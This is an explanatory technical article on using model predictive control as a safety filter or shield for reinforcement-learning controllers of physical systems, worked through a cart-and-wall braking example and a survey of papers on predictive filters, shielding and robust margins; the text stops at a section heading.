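# Model predictive control as a safety oracle for learning controllers: the cost of a query, the deadline for an answer, and computing answers in advance

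## Learned controllers, physical limits and planning ahead

Model predictive control (MPC) is a way of steering a physical system, such as a vehicle, a robot arm or a chemical process. At every step, a computer makes a short plan, carries out only the beginning of it, and then plans again. MPC is usually used to make the system perform a task, such as following a road or holding a temperature. Control researchers also use it more narrowly, to check the actions that another controller proposes before they reach the machine. The other controller is typically a learning controller, which chooses actions by a rule learned from data and has no safety guarantee of its own. The planner then serves as a safety oracle, a procedure that takes the system's state and a proposed action and reports whether it can certify the pair as safe.

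### A cart in front of a wall

A cart is rolling towards a wall. Its state at any moment consists of its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. The action, which control papers usually call the input, is the acceleration a. The motor can set it anywhere between -2 and 2 m/s², with negative values for braking. A digital controller picks an action, holds it for a fixed time called the sampling period, here 0.1 s, and then picks the next one.

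A dynamics model is a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. For the cart, school mechanics supplies it:

next d = d − 0.1·v − 0.005·a

next v = v + 0.1·a

The 0.005 is 0.1²/2, from the formula for distance under constant acceleration. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the update for any system as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state, u the action, k the step number and w any outside disturbance. For now, the cart has no disturbance.

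The constraints are the limits on states and actions. The cart must keep d at or above zero, so it may touch the wall only at a standstill, and a must stay between -2 and 2. The motor cannot exceed its maximum however badly the controller behaves, but a bad controller can drive the cart into the wall.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it act. After each action the learner receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its rule for choosing actions (the policy, often a neural network) to increase the total reward over time. Model-free reinforcement learning needs no dynamics model, because the controller learns from experience once the designer has defined the states, actions and reward. Schoellig and colleagues describe this approach as data-hungry and without intrinsic guarantees. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *A predictive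 safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* that most reinforcement learning methods, including the most popular ones, have no explicit way to include limits on states and actions.

If a designer subtracts reward for hitting a wall, a learner without a model finds out about that penalty by hitting the wall, probably many times. To improve, it has to keep trying actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. In a simulator this exploration uses only computing time, but it can break a real machine. Jun and Joa (2026) study automated parking in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* and name property damage, loss of trust and human harm as the risks of unsafe behaviour. They trained four parking policies for 200,000 steps each. At their sampling period of 0.1 s, that would take about five and a half hours of driving per policy on a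 real car, and the car would have to collide for the policy to learn from the collision penalty.

### The point of no return

The obvious safeguard is to run the dynamics model one step ahead and refuse any action whose next state breaks a limit. For the cart this works badly. Suppose that d is 1.2 m and v is 2 m/s. Under full braking the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop, so each proposed action can be set against the braking distance that follows from it:

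| Proposed a (m/s²) | Next d (m) | Next v (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 1.01 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 2.2 | 1.21 |

All three next states lie about a metre from the wall, and a one-step check accepts them all. After the last action, though, the cart needs 1.21 m to stop and has only 0.99 m, so it will crash even though it is still within its limits. If the controller brakes as hard as it can from then on, the cart completes six more steps without touching anything, and each step passes the check. It hits the wall during the seventh at a little over 0.9 m/s. By the time the check rejects an action, no acceptable action is left.

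In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a car in a bend. If the steering angle fails to match the curve for a fraction of a second, the car is still on the road but may already be in a state from which no steering can keep it there.

So an action is safe only if later actions can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. For the cart, this means d must be at least v²/4 after the action. Most systems of interest have more than two state variables and dynamics that do not reduce to a braking formula, so one has to search for those later actions.

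### Measure, plan, act, repeat

MPC is such a search, run over and over. Say that the task is to park the cart half a metre from the wall, and that the planner looks N = 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds. N is the horizon. (Jun and Joa's horizons are of the same order, 10 and 20 steps.) One round of the loop goes like this:

1. Measure d and v.
2. Search for 20 accelerations, each between -2 and 2, such that the dynamics model keeps d at or above zero throughout and some score is as good as possible. The score could be the sum of the squared distances from the parking spot.
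3. Apply the first of the 20 accelerations for 0.1 s.
4. Drop the other 19 and go back to the measurement.

The controller discards 19 of the 20 planned steps each time because the model is never quite right. A wheel slips or the floor slopes, and after 0.1 s the cart is not exactly at its planned position. Measuring again and replanning corrects the error before it can grow. The 20-step window moves forward with the cart, which is why the literature calls it a receding horizon.

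Unlike the one-step check, the 20-step plan includes the braking. At 2 m/s² the cart can lose 4 m/s in two seconds, so the plan is long enough for a full stop from any speed up to 4 m/s, and the search will find one if there is enough track. The plan alone does not ensure safety after its last step. The usual remedy is to require that it end in a terminal set, a region where a simple known controller keeps the system safe forever.

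### Checking somebody else's action

To turn this planner into a safety oracle, we remove the parking score and keep the model, the limits and the horizon. The learning controller proposes an action. The oracle fixes that action as the first step of the plan and searches for any 19 further actions that keep the cart within its limits and bring it somewhere safe. A query is one such check, for one state and one proposed action. If the search succeeds, the proposed action goes to the motor and the 19 actions found become the backup plan.

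At d = 1.2 m and v = 2 m/s, a proposal of a = 0 passes, because ten steps of full braking afterwards stop the cart exactly at the wall. A proposal of a = 2 fails. A bare oracle only returns pass or fail. A safety filter is more useful because it returns a certified action as close as possible to the one proposed, in this case 0 instead of 2. Wabersich and Zeilinger build their filter by replacing the task score with the distance between the proposed action and the first action of the plan. If the proposal is safe, that distance is zero and the filter leaves the proposal unchanged.

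In ordinary MPC the system ideally follows the predicted plan, since that is what the planner optimised. A safety filter's plan is a backup, used only if the next query fails. Wabersich and colleagues stress that this plan need not accomplish the task and can consist of much simpler behaviour than the learning controller is attempting. For the cart, the plan can always be to brake, whether the learning controller is trying to park, save energy or push a box. This is also why Wabersich and Zeilinger expect a safety filter to be, in general, easier to find than a controller that does the task well within the same limits. The filter also works regardless of where a proposal comes from, and they suggest putting one between a student driver and a car.

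A filter that only ensures safety can leave the task undone. In simulation, Jun and Joa gave a filter a learned policy that proposes four parking manoeuvres at once, each with a weight. In 50 layouts, an extra wall blocked the side that the policy favoured. With a filter tied to the highest-weighted manoeuvre, the car never reached a parking spot in these layouts, and in the episode they illustrate it stops near the wall. Their own filter can move the car towards any of the four manoeuvres. Over 100 layouts, blocked and open, the car reached a spot 98 times with a horizon of 10 steps and 99 times with 20, without a collision. The collision result should be read with some caution, because the simulated car reaches any commanded speed by the next step. It can stop within 0.3 m from its top speed of 3 m/s, so it is almost never too late for it to brake. Avoiding collisions would be harder with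 a cart that needs a metre to stop.

A subtler limitation is that a filter receives only the current proposed action, not the later ones. Wabersich and colleagues show the effect in a simulation of an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its pivot, with a controller that applies full torque one way and then the other for six seconds. They computed an ideal filter using all of those proposed actions in advance. It overrode the controller for a little under two seconds at the start and then let everything through. The realistic filters, without that information, had to keep correcting and deviated considerably more from the proposed actions in total.

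### From Simplex to predictive filters

The practice of backing up an untrusted controller with a trusted one predates the current interest in learning. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace it to a 1998 paper on the Simplex architecture, but Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) had already described Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They were concerned with software upgrades, because factories and defence systems kept running outdated software for fear that a faulty replacement would halt everything. In one anecdote, a line manager turns down a proven process improvement because the last code change had taken the whole process down. Simplex runs the new software on the live system next to a trusted safety unit, which can keep the system in a safe state if the new software misbehaves. They demonstrated this by balancing an inverted pendulum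 and inviting the audience to insert bugs into the control program while it ran. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, examined the control questions this raises and applied the scheme to a deposition process used in making semiconductors.

A neural network can easily take the place of the new software. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) adapted the scheme to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They note that in the traditional version the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, which is an excessive response to a single bad proposal. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the approach to deep networks on a pendulum and a small rover.

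Knowing when to switch is the difficult part of any such scheme. Sha and colleagues compare their safety margin to the shortest distance to the edge of a cliff. That works for someone standing still, but the cart's margin has to grow with the square of its speed, and for a complicated system someone must work out the whole boundary beforehand. Simple methods give an overly restrictive boundary. Wabersich and colleagues built a switching filter for their pendulum from a standard stabilising controller. It respected the limits, but its safe region covered only a small part of the permitted angles and speeds, and the torque chattered near the boundary.

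Wabersich and Zeilinger mention control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region, and a 2011 framework by Gillula and Tomlin in which a precomputed safe policy can override a reinforcement learner. Both depend on an explicit description of what is safe, which is hard to obtain for large or strongly nonlinear systems. The predictive safety filter doesn't need this description because it uses optimisation to search for a backup plan from the system's current state. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested it in simulation on a pendulum and on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Model predictive shielding is closely related but skips the optimisation. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the shield simulates one fixed backup policy forward from the next state and hands control to that policy if the simulation does not stay safe.

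The predictive filter thus moves most of the work from design time to run time, and whether that is a good trade depends on three questions. What does a certificate prove, given that the plan ends after N steps and the model is only approximately right? How much computation does a query take, when the next action is due in a tenth of a second or less? Should answers be computed at every step while the system runs, or computed in advance for all the states it might visit and stored?

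## What it takes to certify one action in one state

### The planning problem, line by line

The simplest filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger propose assumes a perfect dynamics model. At every step it solves an optimisation problem whose unknowns are N planned actions, p(0) to p(N−1). Through the model, these actions determine the planned states, z(0) to z(N). If u is the action that the learning controller has just proposed, the filter has to

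minimise |u − p(0)|

while meeting six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| z(0) = x(k) | The plan starts in the measured state | for example d = 1.15, v = 2 |
| z(i+1) = f(z(i), p(i)) | Each planned state follows from the one before | the two update formulas |
| z(i) within the state limits | No planned state breaks a limit | d ≥ 0 |
| p(i) within the action limits | The motor can carry out every action | −2 ≤ a ≤ 2 |
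| (z(i), p(i)) in the trusted region | The plan uses the model only where it is right | always true |
| z(N) in the terminal set | The plan ends somewhere safe | v = 0 and d ≥ 0 |

The filter then applies p(0) and keeps the rest as the backup plan.

Wabersich and Zeilinger include the trusted region because they have in mind models learned from data, which may be accurate in some states and useless in others. The cart's formulas hold in every state, so the cart example doesn't need this condition. The terminal set consists of the states in which the cart is stopped before the wall, and the simple controller a = 0 keeps it safe there by leaving it at rest.

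In this problem, the learning controller affects only the quantity to minimise. The six conditions describe the cart, the motor and the wall, so they would be the same for any other source of proposals.

Wabersich and colleagues also describe a yes/no form, which fixes p(0) = u and checks whether the other N−1 actions can be chosen so that all the conditions hold. It has nothing to minimise and returns either a plan or a refusal. Both forms pass the same proposals. When the yes/no form refuses a proposal, either the stored backup plan supplies an action or the learning controller has to propose again. The filter form instead returns the nearest action it can certify. It fails to return an action only if it can certify none in that state, which is much more serious than one bad proposal.

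### Why a plan now means a plan later

A plan covers N steps, about a second for the cart, but the filter is supposed to keep the system safe indefinitely. It can do this if the planning problem is recursively feasible, meaning that if it has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next. Wabersich and colleagues prove recursive feasibility by reusing the old plan.

Suppose the problem had a solution at step k. The system carries out p(0) and, because the model is exact, arrives in z(1). Now drop the action just used and append a new one, e, which the terminal controller would choose in state z(N):

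p(1), p(2), …, p(N−1), e

The shifted plan starts in z(1), the system's current state, and passes through z(2) to z(N). The old plan already kept these states within the limits, including z(N), because the terminal set lies inside the limits. The appended action then leads from z(N) to another state in the terminal set. The shifted plan therefore meets every condition, so the problem at step k+1 has at least one solution. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

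The shifted plan may suit the next proposal badly, and the filter will often find a better one. For the proof it only has to exist. The argument rests on five premises:

1. The model is exact for the states and actions in the plan. Otherwise the system does not arrive in z(1), and the shifted plan starts from the wrong place.
2. The controller knows the state exactly. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements throughout.
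3. The limits do not change. If somebody pushes the wall ten centimetres towards the cart between two steps, the old plan may end inside it. (A designer can deal with a moving obstacle by adding its position to the state, provided that the model predicts its movement.)
4. From every state in the terminal set, some permitted action leads to a state in the terminal set. Control theorists call such a set control invariant.
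5. A plan exists at the very first step. The proof carries feasibility forward, but it has to start with it.

None of these premises concerns the learning controller, so the proof holds even if the proposals come from an untrained network or a random number generator. The solver does not have to find the best plan, only one that meets the conditions. If it finds none in time, the old plan is still available.

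Wabersich and Zeilinger weaken the fourth premise. They require only that some known controller keeps the system within its limits once the system has entered the terminal set, even if the system later leaves that set. For the cart, such a set could be "slower than 0.2 m/s and at least a metre from the wall". A cart that enters this set barely a metre from the wall can brake safely, but it may end up 0.99 m from the wall, outside the set. The appended action may then fail the last condition, and the N-step problem may have no solution. But the old plan without its first action still leads into the terminal set in N−1 steps, so their algorithm solves the problem again with the horizon shortened by one. If the problem keeps having no solution at the longer horizon, the horizon shrinks to zero. The system is then in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over.

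Under their definition, an action is certified if the filter returns it unchanged and the system then stays safe with the filter running at every later step. The certificate therefore covers one action in one state. It does not cover the learning controller's next action, and it lapses if someone disconnects the filter.

### Safe now, safe for a while, safe for good

At least four different properties can go by the name "safe". For the cart, each of them can be put as a minimum distance from the wall. At 2 m/s these are:

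| Property of the state | Smallest distance |
|---|---|
| Within the limits now | 0 m |
| Able to stay within them for 5 steps | 0.75 m |
| Able to stay within them for ever (viable) | 1.00 m |
| Certified with N = 10 | 1.00 m |
| Certified with N = 9 | no distance suffices |

(The 0.75 m is the distance that the cart covers in half a second of full braking, as its speed falls from 2 to 1 m/s.)

Viability is the property that matters, and it is the hardest to check because it concerns an infinite future. Wabersich and colleagues call the set of all viable states the maximal control invariant set. The other two forward-looking properties approximate viability. Requiring only an N-step plan, with no terminal set, can admit states that are not viable, because it ignores whatever comes after the last step. If the plan must also reach the terminal set, every certified state is viable, as the proof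 shows, but this test rejects viable states that cannot reach the set in N steps.

The two approximations therefore make opposite errors. A false acceptance certifies an action that leads to a violation, while a false rejection refuses an action that was safe. Under the five premises, the optimization problem that includes a terminal set produces no false acceptances, but it does reject some safe actions.

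### The cart at 1.15 metres

Let the cart be 1.15 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. The actions that pass depend heavily on the horizon and on how the plan has to end:

| Horizon | Required end | Actions that pass | A proposed 0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | stopped before the wall | −2 to −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | stopped before the wall | only −2 | −2 |
| 9 | stopped before the wall | none | no answer |
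| 5 | none | −2 to 2 | 0 |

With N = 11, a first action a leaves the cart at

d = 1.15 − 0.2 − 0.005a = 0.95 − 0.005a

v = 2 + 0.1a

and ten steps remain in which to stop. The shortest way to do it is to brake fully for nine steps, which takes off 1.8 m/s, and to remove the remaining 0.2 + 0.1a in the tenth. During the nine steps the average speed is 1.1 + 0.1a, so the cart covers 0.99 + 0.09a metres in 0.9 s. The tenth step adds 0.01 + 0.005a. The cart stops in time if

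1 + 0.095a ≤ 0.95 − 0.005a

and this holds for every a up to −0.5.

If the learning controller proposes to coast, the filter applies −0.5 instead. The cart is then 0.9525 m from the wall at 1.95 m/s, and the backup plan is nine actions of −2, then one of −1.5, which stop it exactly at the wall. The shifted plan for the next query is the same ten actions followed by a 0, which keeps the cart still for a tenth of a second.

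The braking rule from the previous section, d ≥ v²/4 after the action, puts the true boundary at about −0.48. Proposals between −0.5 and −0.48 are false rejections, which do little harm. They occur because the plan has to bring the cart to rest exactly at the end of a step. Adding a twelfth step removes this restriction by letting the cart brake into a slow backward roll and stop from there. The problem then accepts everything up to −0.476, which is slightly too much because it checks the distance only at the sampling instants, and between two of them the cart would run about half a millimetre into the wall. This error is trivial for this cart, but the designer has to add a margin for a faster system or a longer sampling period.

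With N = 10 the false rejections become serious. Each step can reduce the speed by at most 0.2 m/s, so the cart needs all ten steps at full braking to lose 2 m/s. Only the action −2 passes, although full braking would stop the cart 15 cm short of the wall and gentler braking would also have been safe.

With N = 9 the best plan still ends at 0.2 m/s, which is outside the terminal set, so the oracle rejects every action. It would do so even if the wall were a kilometre away. A cart that starts from rest under this filter would never reach such a state, because the filter would not let it exceed 1.6 m/s, the speed it can lose in the eight steps after the first. The short horizon therefore limits the cart's speed unnecessarily on a long empty track.

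Without a terminal set and with N = 5, even full acceleration passes. After a = 2, the cart is 0.94 m from the wall at 2.2 m/s. Four steps of full braking slow it to 1.4 m/s over 0.72 m, leaving it 0.22 m from the wall. The plan ends there with every limit respected, but the cart needs 0.49 m to stop from 1.4 m/s.

This is a false acceptance, and recursive feasibility fails almost immediately. A five-step plan still exists right after the acceleration. But after one step of full braking, the cart is moving at 2 m/s with 0.73 m left, and five more steps of braking would cover 0.75 m. The problem no longer has a solution, and the cart will hit the wall at about 1 m/s. The oracle detects the danger two steps too late, as the one-step check did in the previous section.

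### Longer horizons and larger terminal sets

A longer plan or a larger target region reduces false rejections. In Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum example, with steps of 0.05 s, the certified set grows visibly as the horizon N increases from 2 to 5 to 20, until it converges to the set of all viable states. They also measured how far five filters altered the proposed actions over ten seconds. The predictive filter with 20 steps altered them least, and the one with 2 steps altered them most, even more than the filters that don't plan at all.

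If the designer enlarges the cart's terminal set to include every state with d ≥ v²/4, a one-step plan is enough, and the filter accepts exactly the proposals up to −0.48. But the designer then has to know the whole safe region beforehand, which the predictive filter was meant to avoid. At the other extreme, any resting state within the limits can serve as a terminal set, though Wabersich and colleagues warn that this can be rather conservative. For most systems the choice lies in between. A common improvement is to use a neighbourhood of the resting state in which a standard stabilising controller provably works. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) lists this option along with any other set, possibly conservative, for which a safe controller is known.

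The terminal set can also grow during operation. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, identify short horizons and model uncertainty as the main causes of overly cautious interventions. To compensate for a short horizon, they enlarge the safe set with backup plans that the filter computed earlier. This works because every state along such a plan already has a known path into the terminal set. They demonstrate the method, which is for linear systems, on numerical examples with up to 16 state variables.

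### Simulating one backup policy

Anyone who looks at the cart knows that the backup plan is to brake, and an optimiser adds little. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, builds on this observation. His shield needs a backup policy, which is a fixed rule for getting out of trouble, and a set of invariant states, in which that policy is guaranteed to keep the system safe for good. The invariant states play the part of the terminal set. A query then takes four steps:

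1. Simulate the learned action to get the next state.
2. From there, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. Answer yes if the simulation reaches an invariant state without breaking a limit on the way. Answer no if it breaks a limit first or runs out of steps.
4. After a yes, apply the learned action. After a no, apply the action of the backup policy in the current state.

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the simulation from it succeeds, and his safety proof is another induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield allows the learned action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If the shield applies the backup action instead, the system moves one step along a path that already leads to an invariant state, so the next state is also recoverable.

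Suppose the cart's backup policy brakes fully, then brakes less in the last step so that the cart stops exactly. With enough simulated steps, the shield accepts the same actions as the filter with N = 11, which are those up to −0.5, because no plan stops the cart sooner than braking does. If the proposed action is 0, the filter corrects it to −0.5, but the shield brakes at −2 because it can choose only between the proposal and the backup policy.

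The backup policy also determines which states count as recoverable. If it brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs two metres to stop from 2 m/s, so the state at 1.15 m no longer counts as recoverable, even though the motor could stop the cart in one metre. The predictive filter searches over all plans, including the one the backup policy would follow, so with the same terminal set and a matching horizon it certifies everything that the shield does, and often more.

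The advantage of Bastani's method is its simplicity. A query takes at most N simulated backup steps, with no optimisation, and it handles nonlinear dynamics as easily as linear ones. Earlier certification schemes, such as *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), concentrated on linear systems, for which the optimisation problem is tractable. If a simulation takes too long, the shield can stop it and reject the action without invalidating the safety proof.

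The backup policy can even be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield relies on it only after a simulation has shown that it succeeds from the state in question. A badly trained network therefore makes the shield refuse more actions but does not cause accidents. Only the controller for the invariant states needs a proof in advance.

Bastani tested the shield in simulation on a cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole, with the pole's angle limited to 0.15 rad. He trained the learned policy on runs of 200 steps, and over that length it stayed within the limit even without the shield. When he ran the same policy for 1,000 steps without the shield, the cart still travelled well, but almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the shield, all of them were safe. He also tried the shield without its trained recovery policy, leaving it able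 only to hold the pole steady near a resting position. This version also kept every state safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the invariant states. Bastani acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee does not strictly hold in this experiment, because he computed the invariant states from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

Later work relaxes the assumption of exact, deterministic dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) requires only that a state be recoverable with high probability under a model learned from data.

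A backup policy can also keep a robot from finishing its task. If the policy stops the robot in front of an obstacle, it will stop it there again on the next attempt, even if there is plenty of room to steer around. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) keeps Bastani's test but changes what happens when an action fails it. A planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximizes reward over the next few steps, five in the experiments, plus the learning controller's estimate of the reward after that. Every state on the planned path must be recoverable under the backup policy, so the search for reward cannot weaken the safety argument. If the planner finds no such path, the shield uses the backup policy.

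Banerjee and colleagues compared the two shields on eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. In the hardest, a robot has to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls around its goal. For a robot that can accelerate in any direction, the original shield intervened about 240 times per episode and the average return was −0.9. The shield with the planner intervened 24 times per episode, and the return was 13.0. Across all tasks, they report 76 per cent fewer interventions, which matches their figures for the individual tasks (an average of about 21 against 90 per episode), although the averages quoted in their text are somewhat higher. Part of the reduction comes from what the policy learned during training. In the hardest task, the original shield also kept pushing the robot back out of the first opening, so most runs never got past it. Both shields need a perfect deterministic model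 of the robot and the moving walls.

### Limits that nobody has written down

All the methods so far begin with a list of limits, but for some machines no such list exists. Whether a fast robot tips over on rough ground, for example, depends on its speed, the slope, the grip of its wheels and any stone under them. An engineer can simulate the fall but could hardly write down the set of states that lead to it. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) instead tests whether the robot can undo the action, using an algorithm called SAVMPC (Safety Assessment Via Model-Predictive Control).

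An action can be certified with a simulator and one strong assumption: once a system enters an unsafe state, it can never return to a safe one. For example, a robot that falls on its back cannot get up. Suppose the system is in a known safe state x and the proposed action leads to x′. If some sequence of actions leads from x′ back to x, then x′ and every state on the way must be safe, because an unsafe state cannot lead to a safe one. Once the system moves to x′, that state becomes the known safe state for the next query. Each certificate therefore depends on the earlier ones, and the first depends on knowing that the starting state is safe.

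This argument needs no terminal set, because the system could repeat the loop from x to x′ and back forever without entering an unsafe state. An exact return to x therefore proves that x′ is viable, and a state from which a crash is unavoidable fails the test even before the crash happens.

To look for a way back, Pflueger and Everett use model predictive path integral control, a planning method that tries many random action sequences in the simulator and concentrates on the promising ones. The method can use a simulator whose equations are hidden, but random sampling will practically never hit x exactly, so they accept any plan that comes within a distance δ of x in at most T steps. This tolerance makes the method usable, but a successful search no longer proves that the action is safe. If x lies within δ of the unsafe region, an accepted plan may end in an unsafe state. As they state the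 relaxed problem, the plan may also have zero steps, so an action that moves the system by less than δ passes without any search, which would be a poor test for a slow robot next to a cliff.

In their main test of accuracy, a simulated robot moves at random among 15 evenly spaced obstacles inside a boundary. They ran 300,000 trajectories of ten steps for each of two tolerances and compared every answer with that of a true oracle, which knew where the obstacles were:

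| Tolerance δ | Disagreements | Average distance from the nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 264,064 | 0.302 |
| 0.150 | 27,974 | 0.081 |

All the disagreements Pflueger and Everett found, at both tolerances, were false rejections. If every trajectory ran its full length, there were three million queries, of which SAVMPC wrongly rejected about 9 per cent at the tight tolerance and 1 per cent at the loose one. Errors at the loose tolerance were mostly close to the obstacles, but at the tight tolerance they also occurred in open space, where the planner had failed to find an existing way back.

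The absence of false acceptances is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Pflueger and Everett do not report how many of the proposed actions were unsafe, and only an unsafe action can be falsely accepted. Even if 1,000 had been unsafe, seeing no false acceptances would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 3 in 1,000. The robot was also easy to certify because its actions set its speed and turning rate directly, so it had no momentum and could undo most movements within a step or two.

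The test is far more demanding for the cart because it has momentum. If the cart takes the safe action −0.5 when it is 1.15 m from the wall and approaching at 2 m/s, undoing that action means returning to the same distance and again approaching at 2 m/s. The cart must brake to a stop, reverse to more than two metres from the wall and then accelerate towards it. That takes about four seconds, or some 40 steps, whereas a plan that only stops the cart needs ten. With a horizon shorter than about 40 steps, SAVMPC would reject the action. It would also reject harmless actions that no plan can undo, such as using up fuel, if the state includes the fuel level and the tolerance does not cover the difference.

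The assumption about unsafe states can also fail, which causes false acceptances. Suppose the cart is on a long track and also has a speed limit of 2.1 m/s. From 2 m/s, full acceleration takes it to 2.2 m/s, but it can then slow down, back up and return to where it was, so the test passes an action that broke the limit. SAVMPC is therefore suited to preventing falls, crashes and other permanent damage, but not to enforcing limits on temperature, speed or pressure that a system can briefly exceed and recover from, unless the simulator ends the run at each violation.

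Both of the tasks on which Pflueger and Everett trained learning controllers end an episode at the first violation. One is balancing a pole with a reward for leaning it close to its limit of 12 degrees, and the other is driving to a goal on the far side of a sinkhole. Averages over ten training runs were:

| Controller | Pole: episodes with a violation | Pole: final reward | Sinkhole: episodes with a violation | Sinkhole: final reward |
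|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 77.3% | 542 | 4.6% | 959 |
| True oracle as shield | 0% | 538 | 0% | 782 |
| SAVMPC as shield | 0% | 534 | 0% | 843 |

SAVMPC prevented all violations on both tasks without being given the limits. Two earlier methods that learn whether an action is reversible still had violations in 35 and 59 per cent of the pole episodes. On the sinkhole task, SAVMPC earned more reward than the true oracle, but the difference means little because the standard deviations were about 100 and 88. Both shields reduced reward on that task compared with no shield.

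When SAVMPC rejects a proposed action in these experiments, the learning controller draws another, and after a fixed number of rejections the algorithm abandons the episode and resets the simulation. A real robot can't be reset this way, so it would have to follow its stored return plans from each state to the one before it. Each plan may end as far as δ from the state where the next one begins, so the robot would have to replan on the way back.

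## Certificates when the model is wrong

### Worn brakes

The proof that having a plan now guarantees having one later assumes an exact model, which no real machine has. At 1.15 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the filter with N = 11 certified the action −0.5, which leaves the cart 0.9525 m from the wall at 1.95 m/s. If worn brakes give at most 1.8 m/s² when the controller commands 2, stopping from 1.95 m/s takes 1.95²/3.6, or about 1.06 m, and the cart hits the wall at roughly 0.6 m/s. Full braking from the start would have stopped the cart in 1.11 m, with 4 cm to spare, so the certified action took it from a safe state to an unsafe one.

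Replanning comes too late to help. After the first 0.1 s of braking, the cart is 0.767 m from the wall and moving at 1.77 m/s. Even perfect brakes would need 0.783 m to stop it, so the planning problem no longer has a solution.

A designer who distrusts the brakes can plan with weaker ones. If b is the weakest full braking that the designer allows for, the braking rule becomes d ≥ v²/(2b) after the action:

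| Assumed braking b (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 2 m/s (m) | Actions that pass at 1.15 m and 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | −2 to −0.48 |
| 1.9 | 1.05 | −2 to −0.95 |
| 1.8 | 1.11 | −2 to −1.44 |
| 1.7 | 1.18 | none |

With b = 1.8 the worn brakes are no longer a danger. But if the brakes are fine, the filter now falsely rejects every action between −1.44 and −0.48. With b = 1.7 the filter has no answer in this state, but it would have slowed the cart earlier, so the cart would never have reached this state.

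This remedy adds no computation, but the designer must know which part may fail and in which direction. For a general system with an error in every state variable, the designer needs a margin that works without that knowledge.

### Limits that tighten along the plan

The further ahead a plan looks, the further the machine may have drifted from it, so the margin should grow with each planned step. Wabersich and Zeilinger write every limit in the form "something ≤ 1". A speed limit of 2.5 m/s, for instance, becomes v/2.5 ≤ 1. At planned step i they replace the 1 with 1 − ε(i), where

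ε(0) = 0

ε(i+1) = ε(i) + (√ρ)^i · ε

and therefore

ε(i) = ε · (1 − (√ρ)^i) / (1 − √ρ)

The action limits and the terminal set shrink in the same way. The designer chooses ε, the margin added at the first step. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can return the system to a planned path, with smaller values meaning a faster return. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.25, the margin grows from 2 to 3 to 3.5 per cent and never exceeds 4 per cent. With ρ close to 1, it grows by almost 2 percentage points at every step.

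The schedule repairs the proof from the previous section. After one step, the machine is not quite where the old plan put it, but a new plan can steer back towards the old one so that the deviation shrinks by a factor of √ρ per step. Step i+1 of the old plan is step i of the new one, so the margin required there drops from ε(i+1) to ε(i). The difference, (√ρ)^i · ε, is enough to cover the remaining deviation, provided that the model's one-step error is small enough compared with ε. The proof only requires that a controller that steers this way exists, and the filter never runs it.

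The margins can be computed quickly at design time. The online problem keeps the same unknowns and the same number of constraints, and Wabersich and Zeilinger say its complexity is close to that of ordinary MPC.

However, the margins restrict the length of the horizon. In their pendulum simulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger use ρ = 0.999, ε = 0.02 and N = 50. By the formula, the limits at step 25 are half their original size. At step 50, the terminal set has shrunk from 30 degrees on either side of the hanging position to less than half a degree. With a 51st step, it would be empty. A longer horizon only removes false rejections when the model is exact, but with these margins it can rule out every plan.

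### Tubes

A fixed schedule of margins has to cover the worst error allowed anywhere, but a tube is a margin computed for one particular plan. The tube is a region around the planned path that contains every state the real system might reach while following the plan. The filter requires the whole tube to stay within the limits.

If the cart's acceleration may be off by 0.2 m/s² in either direction, then after ten steps its tube extends 0.1 m to either side of the planned position and 0.2 m/s to either side of the planned speed. Tube methods limit this growth with a feedback rule, which adds a correction to the planned action in proportion to the deviation from the plan. The plan must leave part of the range of actions unused to make room for this correction. If it already brakes at the cart's limit of 2 m/s², the feedback rule can't make the cart brake any harder.

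The optimiser must now predict the tube's shape as well as its centre. If the shape is an ellipsoid, the optimiser transforms it at each step using the linearised dynamics, enlarges it to account for the model's uncertainty, and checks the result against every limit. Because the uncertainty can depend on the state and the action, the tube stays narrow where the model is accurate.

### Trusted regions and probabilities

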